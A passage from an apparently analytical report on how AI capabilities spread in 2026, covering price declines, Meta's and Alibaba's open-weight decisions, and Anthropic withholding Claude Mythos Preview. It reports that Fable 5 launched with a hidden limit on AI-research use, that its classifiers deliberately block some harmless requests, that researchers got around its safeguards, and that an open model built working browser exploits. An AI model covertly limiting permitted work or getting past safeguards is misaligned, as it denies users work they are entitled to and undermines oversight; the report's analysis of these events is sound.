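| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark question at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | A task at a given level | Year to August 2026 | 30-fold |
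| Du | Tokens from economy and mid-tier models | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's slow rate does not refute Epoch AI's fast one. Zhu also tried to measure cost per task, but had token counts from only one date and prices for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of record-holders, so could not determine whether it had risen or fallen. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among fairly capable models fell only about 2.3-fold a year. If Epoch AI's models followed roughly the same rate, much of their 13-fold fall must have come from models that need fewer tokens per question.

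A fixed score may also stop representing a fixed capability. Zhu's scale relies on ten older benchmarks to link early and recent models. Six of the nine that Zhu could test showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six lowered the estimated annual price decline from 40–59%, depending on the statistical method, to about 30%, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models. The price of scoring 75% on a public exam can therefore fall faster than the price of the skill it is meant to test.

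### Why prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues separate three causes by comparing open-weight models with the whole market. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips that run it. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones. They attribute the difference, a factor of about 1.15, to shrinking profit margins. Cheaper computing hardware accounts for another factor of 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better algorithms:

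1.15 × 1.4 × 3.2 ≈ 5.3

These factors are rough. On the AIME mathematics test, the same method gives a factor of 2.5 for margins instead of 1.15. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the hardware factor at about 1.3, which would raise the algorithm factor to 3.5. The calculation also includes only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware gain alone.

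"Algorithms" here covers everything that the other two factors leave out, including better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of a model for each token. Many of these gains let a smaller model do the work of a larger one. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. In September 2024 Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, cost $0.08 and scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Computation per token is roughly proportional to parameter count, so the smaller size accounts for a factor of about 58 in the 750-fold fall in price. Better chips, more efficient operation and thinner margins must account for the remaining factor of 13.

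Some companies may also sell below cost to win customers. Zhu warns that subsidised and strategic pricing could make list prices very different from the cost of providing the service. Discounts and company accounts are mostly private, so nobody can say how much of the price decline comes from subsidies.

Subsidies and thin margins are the easiest causes of falling prices to reverse. DeepSeek's price rise of August 2026 shows how quickly a company can reverse them, although the company's costs may have risen too. Shrinking margins also can't sustain a long decline. A company that keeps 80% of its price as profit can cut that price fivefold before it starts losing money, and at Epoch AI's average rate of decline, prices would fall that far in less than eight months.

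Hardware progress is harder to reverse, but the price of renting chips can rise when demand exceeds supply, as it did in late 2026. Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better algorithms are the most durable cause of falling prices, because developers do not forget how to build an efficient model. But progress in algorithms could slow, or leading companies could keep new methods to themselves.

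### How a lead survives falling prices

Cheap AI and a lasting lead can exist together because gains in efficiency have both an access effect, which makes old capabilities cheaper, and a performance effect, which takes the leader further ahead. Pilz and colleagues applied this distinction to the cost of training models, but it works for users too. Suppose the newest capability costs *r* times what a user can pay, and its price falls by a factor of *g* each year. The user has to wait

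*t* = ln *r* / ln *g*

years. If *r* is 10, the wait is about 11 months at Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year. When the capability finally becomes affordable, a newer one may again cost ten times the user's budget, and another 11-month wait begins. Falling prices keep the wait from growing without ever ending it. If the newest models become ten times more expensive relative to the user's budget, the wait doubles.

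Epoch AI found that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Before reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year. Someone who waits a year for a price 13 times lower therefore ends up with a model about 14 points behind the best, nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Some features of the market give the leader a larger advantage than this simple model predicts. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small improvement can make an AI model useful for a new purpose, such as writing text good enough for a chatbot. The leader has the market for that use to itself until others catch up. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably gives their internal teams lower costs and earlier access than outside customers get.

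### The price of the newest models

While old capabilities get cheaper, the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though prices per token generally fell. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one did. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning test.

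Higher spending also explains part of the progress on benchmarks. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, scores among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering. One explanation they offer is that reinforcement learning improved models in those areas without directly making them more expensive to run.

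Newer coding prices show a similar gap. According to a 2026 talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the leading coding agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cost over $4 per task, while a less capable alternative from Cursor cost under 50 cents. A customer who can pay only 50 cents must wait for the leading agents' price to fall by a factor of eight, which would take about ten months at Epoch AI's average rate of decline. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of frontier performance keeps rising, access may concentrate among users with large budgets.

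### What a flattening price would show

Epoch AI found that as a capability ages, the yearly fall in its price normally slows from 13-fold to 4.7-fold. That slowdown lengthens the wait for a tenfold price cut from 11 months to about 18. A price curve that levels off for an old capability therefore doesn't mean that users will wait longer for new ones. A better test compares capabilities of the same age. If scores that models first reached in 2026 become cheaper more slowly in their first year than those from 2024 did, access is slowing.

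Zhu's index already includes a flat period. The capability-adjusted price per token fell by about 56% between January and December 2025, then rose by 5% over the next seven months, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. At the 2025 pace, it would have fallen by another 40% in those seven months, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The flat stretch is weak evidence of slower diffusion. The index falls in steps when cheap new models appear, and half of its total decline came in two months with releases such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. Seven months without such a step may just be a gap between releases. GPT-5.6 Luna reached its very low cost per question in mid-2026, so the lowest cost of reaching a given score could still be falling while the average price per token stayed flat.

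If prices flatten more broadly, comparing open and closed models will help explain why. When closed models become more expensive but hosted open-weight models do not, the likely cause is higher margins. A rise in both points to scarce chips or slower progress in efficiency. In either case, the price increase immediately affects the use of AI services, not rivals' ability to build models.

### Cheap closed models and cheap open-weight models

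In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and medium prices, while closed models mostly held the highest scores. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also rapidly becoming cheaper at any given level of capability. Luna, a closed model, supports this argument.

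However, closed models may be cheap partly because open-weight ones exist. The investment firm a16z attributes lower prices partly to competition between companies that host open models, which reduced profit margins across the industry. If developers stopped releasing good open-weight models, the owners of closed models would have less reason to keep prices low.

The owner of a closed model can withdraw it or restrict who may use it. Gundlach and colleagues found that owners hardly ever change the price of an existing closed model, so withdrawal may be a greater risk than a price increase. Hosted open-weight models can become more expensive, as happened when the cheapest hosts dropped older ones. But another company can offer the same model, or users can run it themselves, so the cost of chips limits how far the price can rise. An ordinary computer may be enough for smaller models. Epoch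 AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

A business that needs answers to a million questions as hard as those in GPQA Diamond would pay $400 at Luna's price, compared with $300,000 at the January 2025 price. If OpenAI withdrew Luna and no rival offered anything similar, the business might have to give up the work. It could continue if it had its own copy of an open-weight model of the same quality and cost.

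## Developers that stop publishing weights or publish them later

A business can keep its own copy of a model only if the developer publishes the weights, which developers decide separately for each model. A decision to withhold weights may be an early sign that diffusion is slowing, but it is easy to reverse. Meta withheld the weights of its best model in April 2026, then began returning to open weights in August. That same month, Alibaba published the weights of its largest model after years of withholding those of its largest models.

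### Meta's closure and partial return

Meta began releasing open-weight models in February 2023 with the first Llama, and its best model in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, was also open. Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, and many users of open-weight models switched to Chinese ones. On 8 April 2026, Meta's reorganised research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The public could use it through Meta's app and website, and selected partners had API access.

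Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), says "we hope to open-source future versions of the model" but gives no date. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, on the same day, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open source models.

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, again with closed weights. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that the launch did not mention open source. Five days later Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also promised "an open weight version of Muse Spark 1.2".

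Mozilla wrote in September that "a major US lab returned to open weights" within the previous six weeks. It did not name the lab but almost certainly meant Meta, which had stopped publishing the weights of its main models and resumed in that period. As of September, Meta's return was limited to Glimmer, which it had trained by distillation from Muse Spark (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta had promised to publish its flagship's weights but had not yet done so.

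Meta kept the promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), doesn't give a version number, but the file name of its artwork includes "1-2".

By then Meta had launched stronger models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, three days before the open release, and is available only through Meta's own services (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta now publishes the weights of an older flagship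 while selling access to its newest one.

### Alibaba's largest models

Alibaba's Qwen team followed a similar policy for years, but divided its models by size instead of age. In 2024 the team already distinguished its large open model, Qwen-72B, from a large closed one, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Alibaba then offered Qwen-Max-0428 and Qwen2.5-Max only as a service. Qwen3-Max-Preview, from September 2025, had over a trillion parameters. Customers could use it only through Alibaba Cloud and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, according to Çelebi's *Alibaba releases Qwen-3-Max-Preview, its largest AI model yet* (2025).

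Open-weight users may not have lost much by going without Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 145, while a smaller Qwen3 model that Alibaba published in July 2025 scores 146. But the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is wide, from 140 to 159, so it may be better than its score suggests.

In spring 2026 Alibaba seemed to be withholding more of its models' weights. Qwen 3.5 Plus, a service it launched in February, ran on a 397-billion-parameter model whose weights it had also published. Epoch AI lists the successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through a service, with a score three points higher. With Qwen 3.6 Plus on 31 March and Muse Spark on 8 April, two leading publishers of open weights released new models without publishing the weights. An observer could reasonably have predicted then that diffusion would slow.

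Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen3.8, however, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reports that the company previewed the model on 19 July and said the weights would follow soon. The hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, opened to customers on 3 August, when Quartz (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to release the weights the following week. They came out late on 12 August, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), and were the first that Alibaba had published for a Max model.

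Alibaba sells a hosted version of the model with features that the published version lacks. According to Qwen's model card, the hosted version adds image input, a mode that answers without a reasoning trace, and a default context window of a million tokens. The downloadable version has a default window of about 262,000 tokens, which users can extend to about a million.

### The delay from service to weights

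People can run a model themselves only once its weights are published, and a licence can still restrict what they do with the weights. The table therefore separates promises from publication and notes the known licence terms. It includes three models that remained closed.

| Model | First service access | Weights published | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 5 September 2025 | No | | Closed |
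| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | Published |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 3 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 9 days | Promised in July, then published under a custom commercial licence |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 71 days | Promised on 10 August, then published under the Muse Model License |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 2 September 2026 | No | | Closed; Meta undecided at launch |
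| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 12 October 2026 | No | | Closed; Meta intends to keep it so |

A launch announcement can mislead readers about when a model's weights become available. Tunguz (2026) describes Kimi K3 as an open-weight model that Moonshot shipped on 16 July, but The Decoder dates the release of the weights to 27 July. In the eleven days between, K3 was in practice a closed model whose weights Moonshot had promised to release.

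Delays like these add directly to the time lag. If a model is *s* days behind the frontier when its service opens, and the developer publishes the weights *d* days later, the lag when the weights come out is

*L* = *s* + *d*

Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Moonshot's wait to publish the weights accounts for 11 of those days, and the other 84 reflect how long it took to build a model that good. If Moonshot had waited 71 days, as Meta did, the lag would have been 155 days with no change in its technical ability. A developer can therefore slow diffusion considerably by delaying its weights, without announcing that it has closed its models.

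An early sign of slowing diffusion would be a developer waiting longer after each flagship's release to publish its weights. In 2026 developers mostly did the opposite. Alibaba, which had never published the weights of its Max models, published one model's weights after nine days. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 100 days after those of K3. Z.ai continued its GLM series, and Epoch AI classes the weights of GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 as unrestricted.

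Licences don't show a single trend either. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as restricted in use, but lists K2.5 and K2.6, from 2026, as unrestricted. Meta's older Llama licences set conditions on redistribution and acceptable use, and required companies above a certain number of monthly users to get permission. Glimmer has none of these conditions. Muse Spark Open comes with "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let many developers use it for free.

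Commercial restrictions matter most to large businesses and companies that host models for others. If a licence made hosting expensive, fewer hosts would compete and prices would stay higher. There was no clear sign of this with Muse Spark Open, which seven outside platforms offered on the first day. A licence also does little to stop misuse by someone willing to break it, because the weights are already on that person's computer.

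### Why developers close and reopen

Patience argues that Meta loses less by releasing weights than its rivals would. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so free copies would compete with their main product. But open weights bring in no direct revenue, and Meta needs money. Its free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was 91% lower than a year earlier, and it planned to invest at least $130 billion over the year.

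Meta also collects less data when it publishes weights. It gives some customers a large discount in return for the right to train on their requests and the model's answers. When people run a downloaded copy, Meta learns nothing about how they use it or where it fails. The best model attracts the most demanding work, so Meta has another reason to keep that model on its own computers.

Safety may explain part of the delay. Meta's technical version of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the April model fell within safe margins in every severe risk category Meta measured, "given its deployment context". Some of the protection came from safeguards in the service around the model, which people who download the weights would not get. A model can therefore be safe enough to offer as a service but not to publish. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, which probably took some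 of the 71 days.

However, safety is a poor explanation for the August reversal. Muse Spark 1.2 is unlikely to have become much safer between its closed launch on 5 August and Wang's promise on 10 August. Zuckerberg has also suggested that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with keeping Muse Wonder closed.

Competition fits the timing better. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 on 27 July, and on 3 August Alibaba was about a week away from publishing Qwen3.8. Patience thinks a change of strategy within five days looks like a response to something. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that is behind can attract developers by giving its model away, but once it catches up, it has something valuable to sell. When Wang judged Muse Spark 1.3 competitive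 with Claude Fable 5.1, Meta stopped short of promising to publish the model's weights.

If that is the main motive, open developers may stop publishing weights once their models succeed. The evidence for this is thin, because Meta also withheld the weights of the original Muse Spark, which Meta itself said was still weak in coding and long tasks. Alibaba published the weights of its best model even though it ranked fifth among all models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It is unknown whether Alibaba would do the same with a model that ranked first.

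Government policy gives Meta another reason to publish some weights. In his August essay, Zuckerberg asked Washington to loosen limits on training data for American open models, to protect distillation and not to restrict foreign open models. These requests are more persuasive from a company that has open models of its own. The European Union's AI Act gives a weaker incentive. It exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Constantin notes that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, a category likely to include frontier models.

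### Whether other developers filled the gap

Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights slowed diffusion only if open-weight users would otherwise have had an equally good model sooner. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark an ECI score of 155.1. Kimi K2.6, which came out twelve days later and was the best open-weight model that spring, scored 151.6. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights at launch, the best open-weight score in late April would have been about 3.5 points higher and less than three points below GPT-5.4 Pro's. The uncertainty ranges of Muse Spark and K2.6 overlap, so the actual difference between them could be smaller or larger.

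Other developers reached Muse Spark's level within months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-June, and GPT-5.4 scores one point above Muse Spark on the ECI. CAISI's tests, however, put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which scores slightly below Muse Spark. Kimi K3 more clearly reached that level. Its weights were released 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and GPT-5.5 scores three points above Muse Spark.

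Open-weight users waited roughly 10 to 16 weeks longer than they would have if Meta had published Muse Spark's weights immediately, on 8 April. If Meta had instead taken 71 days, as it later did with version 1.2, the weights would have come out on 18 June, at about the same time as GLM-5.2. Withholding them would then have delayed open-weight users by zero to six weeks. These estimates combine different indices, but they all suggest a short, one-time delay. Later open-weight models did not fall further behind, and K3.1 Pro's lag at release was shorter than K3's.

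Meta's return made little difference to the best open-weight score either. The company describes Muse Spark Open as the most capable *American* open-weight model, but Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, 47 days after Meta's release, and Ergo held that title by early December. Several companies outside China were publishing large models by December 2026. The American company Thinking Machines had released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 in July, and the French company Mistral released Large 4, with a trillion parameters, in the autumn.

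### Why counting releases misleads

The number of open releases can rise while the best models become less accessible. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. A count of open and closed releases would miss the difference in capability between the two. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference slightly larger than the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

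A company can also publish one generation of models in several sizes. Qwen's release log lists a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 16 February 2026 and three smaller ones on 24 February. The smaller models help people with ordinary computers, but they do not raise the highest capability available for download. Counting all four would make Alibaba look more open that spring, just before it withheld the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus.

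Some counts put models in the wrong group. Tunguz lists Muse Spark among the open-source releases of 2026, although Meta never published the April version's weights. Mozilla's ranking avoids a similar mistake by giving models with promised weights their own category. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models in that ranking were closed and the next four were open.

Fewer people can run the larger published flagships. Meta says that two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold Muse Spark Open. Its 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each, and the two machines have about a terabyte combined. Even at half a byte per parameter, Qwen3.8 would need 1.2 terabytes, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1.4. Most users of those two models will therefore depend on a hosting company, even though the weights are public.

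A more informative record would track the highest score among downloadable models, which developer holds it, and how far behind the next developer is. That gap shows how much would be lost if the leading developer stopped publishing weights.

### Dependence on a few Chinese developers

By that measure, the open frontier depends heavily on China. The best open-weight models of 2026, from Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, all came from two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, so the shares elsewhere may differ.

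When one of these companies withholds a model's weights, the others can soon publish a comparable model because they are close behind. Replacement would take much longer if they all stopped publishing weights at once. A single cause could lead them all to stop, since they share a government and face many of the same limits on chips.

Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much diffusion would slow if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo was 177 days behind, so American open-weight developers trailed Chinese ones by about 84 days. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing that day and American developers had kept up their pace, users could have kept K3.1 Pro but would have waited about three months for an American open-weight model to match it. Open-weight models would then have trailed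 the closed frontier by about six months instead of three. Meta might shorten the three-month wait by publishing Muse Wonder, which it has chosen to keep closed.

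## Claude Mythos and other models withheld from general release

Anyone who uses Meta's services can use Muse Wonder, even though its weights are private. A developer can also restrict the service itself, so that most people can't use the model at all. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Two months later it began selling Fable, a model of similar general ability with safeguards that block its hacking skills.

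### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use.

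Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at hacking. The model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. WaveSpeed quotes the company as saying in April, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". Anthropic aimed to eventually sell models of the same class once it could do so safely.

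Anthropic launched one model as two products on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 was for the Glasswing partners. They differed mainly in their classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a Fable customer asked about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be distilling the model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 users could make cybersecurity requests without this restriction. Anthropic charged the same for both products, $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, which was 60% cheaper than Mythos Preview.

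Fable 5 was initially on sale for only three days. Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

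The two-product arrangement has continued since. When Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes the two as one model with different safeguards. By then, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through verification programmes instead of waiting for an invitation.

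OpenAI also restricted a model in 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that the US government initially told it to limit GPT-5.6 to selected trusted partners. The limit seems to have been short, since GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model from the same family, was in use by mid-2026. Because the government asked for the delay, there is little evidence here about whether OpenAI would have held the model back on its own.

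Some models are never released, even to selected customers, so outsiders know only what the developers choose to publish about them. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated 8 May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. The models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography in December were also unreleased.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Withholding a model matters for diffusion only if the model can do things that public ones cannot. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished two skills that an attacker needs: finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in.

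The evidence is strongest for exploit writing. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single cybersecurity score. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on many tests. Epoch AI gives two explanations. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference, though newer and harder tests did show one. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

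It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided.

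Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools, but those tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this area was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. This saves human time, which often limits how fast a team can fix its software.

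Mythos Preview may have been an ordinary advance in areas other than hacking. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI had not published an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score for the model, but that outside estimates put it on the existing trend.

### How withholding distorts the time lag

Researchers usually count the time lag from the release of a public closed model. Let *a* be the date on which a developer first has a capability, *r* the date on which a model with that capability goes on general sale, and *o* the date on which an open-weight model matches it. The full lag is

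*o* − *a* = (*o* − *r*) + (*r* − *a*)

A count based on public models measures only the first term, *o* − *r*. If developers start holding models back for longer, *r* moves later and the public lag shrinks, even though nobody is copying faster. If developers held every model back for the same time, the public lag would be too short by that amount, but its trend would still be correct.

For Mythos Preview, *a* is no later than 7 April. The best candidate for *r* is 9 June, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 is comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, and Fable 5 is the same model for most requests. If GPT-5.5's general ability was close enough, *r* would be 23 April. The best candidate for *o* is 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had passed Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. By a looser standard, *o* could be 27 July, when the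 weights of Kimi K3 came out, since Fortune called it a Mythos-level model.

| Counted from | To Kimi K3 (27 July) | To Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's announcement, 7 April | 111 days | 211 days |
| GPT-5.5 on general sale, 23 April | 95 days | 195 days |
| Fable 5 on general sale, 9 June | 48 days | 148 days |
| Fable 5 back on sale, 1 July | 26 days | 126 days |

The best matches give a lag of 211 days from the announcement, or 148 days from general release. Counting from general release leaves out 63 days, almost a third of the longer figure. Even 211 days may be an underestimate, because Anthropic had a working version of the model before announcing it.

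The choice of open-weight model matters more than the choice of starting date, because it changes every row by 100 days. Kimi K3 is probably too early a match, since it is level with GPT-5.5, not Fable 5, on Raschka's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be too late, because Fable 5 could be somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, and another open-weight model could have reached Mythos Preview's level first. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro two points above even Fable 5.1. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open-weight models can do well on tests and still generalise less well than closed ones. If so, a true match would come later than the scores suggest.

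If Mythos Preview was stronger than the best public model, including it would have widened Epoch AI's score gap on the last 52 of the 148 days measured in early 2026. Leaving the model out distorts the time lag only months later, when open-weight models reach its level.

Withholding a model can also delay the arrival of an open-weight model that matches it, because other developers cannot query the withheld model in order to distil it and have less chance to study what it does well. The public lag could therefore shrink even while diffusion slows.

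### The separate lag in hacking

Neither Kimi model closely matches Mythos Preview at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did so on none. K3 scored 32% overall, including credit for partial progress, and The Decoder reports a score of 76.2% for the American models. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

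Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is more favourable to K3. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later. But solving a first task is a low bar, and Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2% on the same benchmark.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights, so the model did not settle how long the lag in hacking is. In mid-October, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The lag was therefore more than six months, counted from the April announcement, and still growing. It cannot be calculated from the release of Fable 5, because Fable 5's customers never received the hacking ability.

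However, an open-weight model can be dangerous before it matches Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome.

### A delay or a lasting split

Anthropic's record since April mostly supports the view that withholding is a temporary safety measure. The company said it would release models of this class once its safeguards were strong enough, and it did. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the move to general release took less than three months. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all went on sale without being limited to partners after they were announced. The price has also fallen, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable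 5.2.

Seven months after Mythos Preview, ordinary customers still could not use the full hacking abilities, or many of the biology abilities, of the model they were paying for. In Anthropic's tests at launch, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Wider access for approved organisations helps defenders, but it leaves Anthropic and the government to decide who counts as a defender.

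A developer could also withhold abilities for commercial reasons. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, and that Anthropic backed away from the limit within a day, after researchers accused the company of sabotage. Such a limit would make it harder for other developers to catch up. The quick reversal shows that customers can resist a restriction, but only if they know about it.

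The two readings should be easier to tell apart once open-weight models match Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. When attackers can download a model with that skill, refusing to sell it protects very little. If Anthropic then lets ordinary Fable customers write exploits, the restriction was a safety delay. If it continues to reserve that work for approved organisations, or withholds abilities with no obvious potential for harm, the split is probably lasting.

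The dispute in June shows why this test should be applied over a long period. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit in Amazon's report. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, knowing it would also block more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some safe work to leave a margin for error, and it was also trying to get a government order lifted. A restriction can therefore last a few months beyond its original purpose without being permanent. If several generations of Fable all refused work that free models do well, that would be much stronger evidence.

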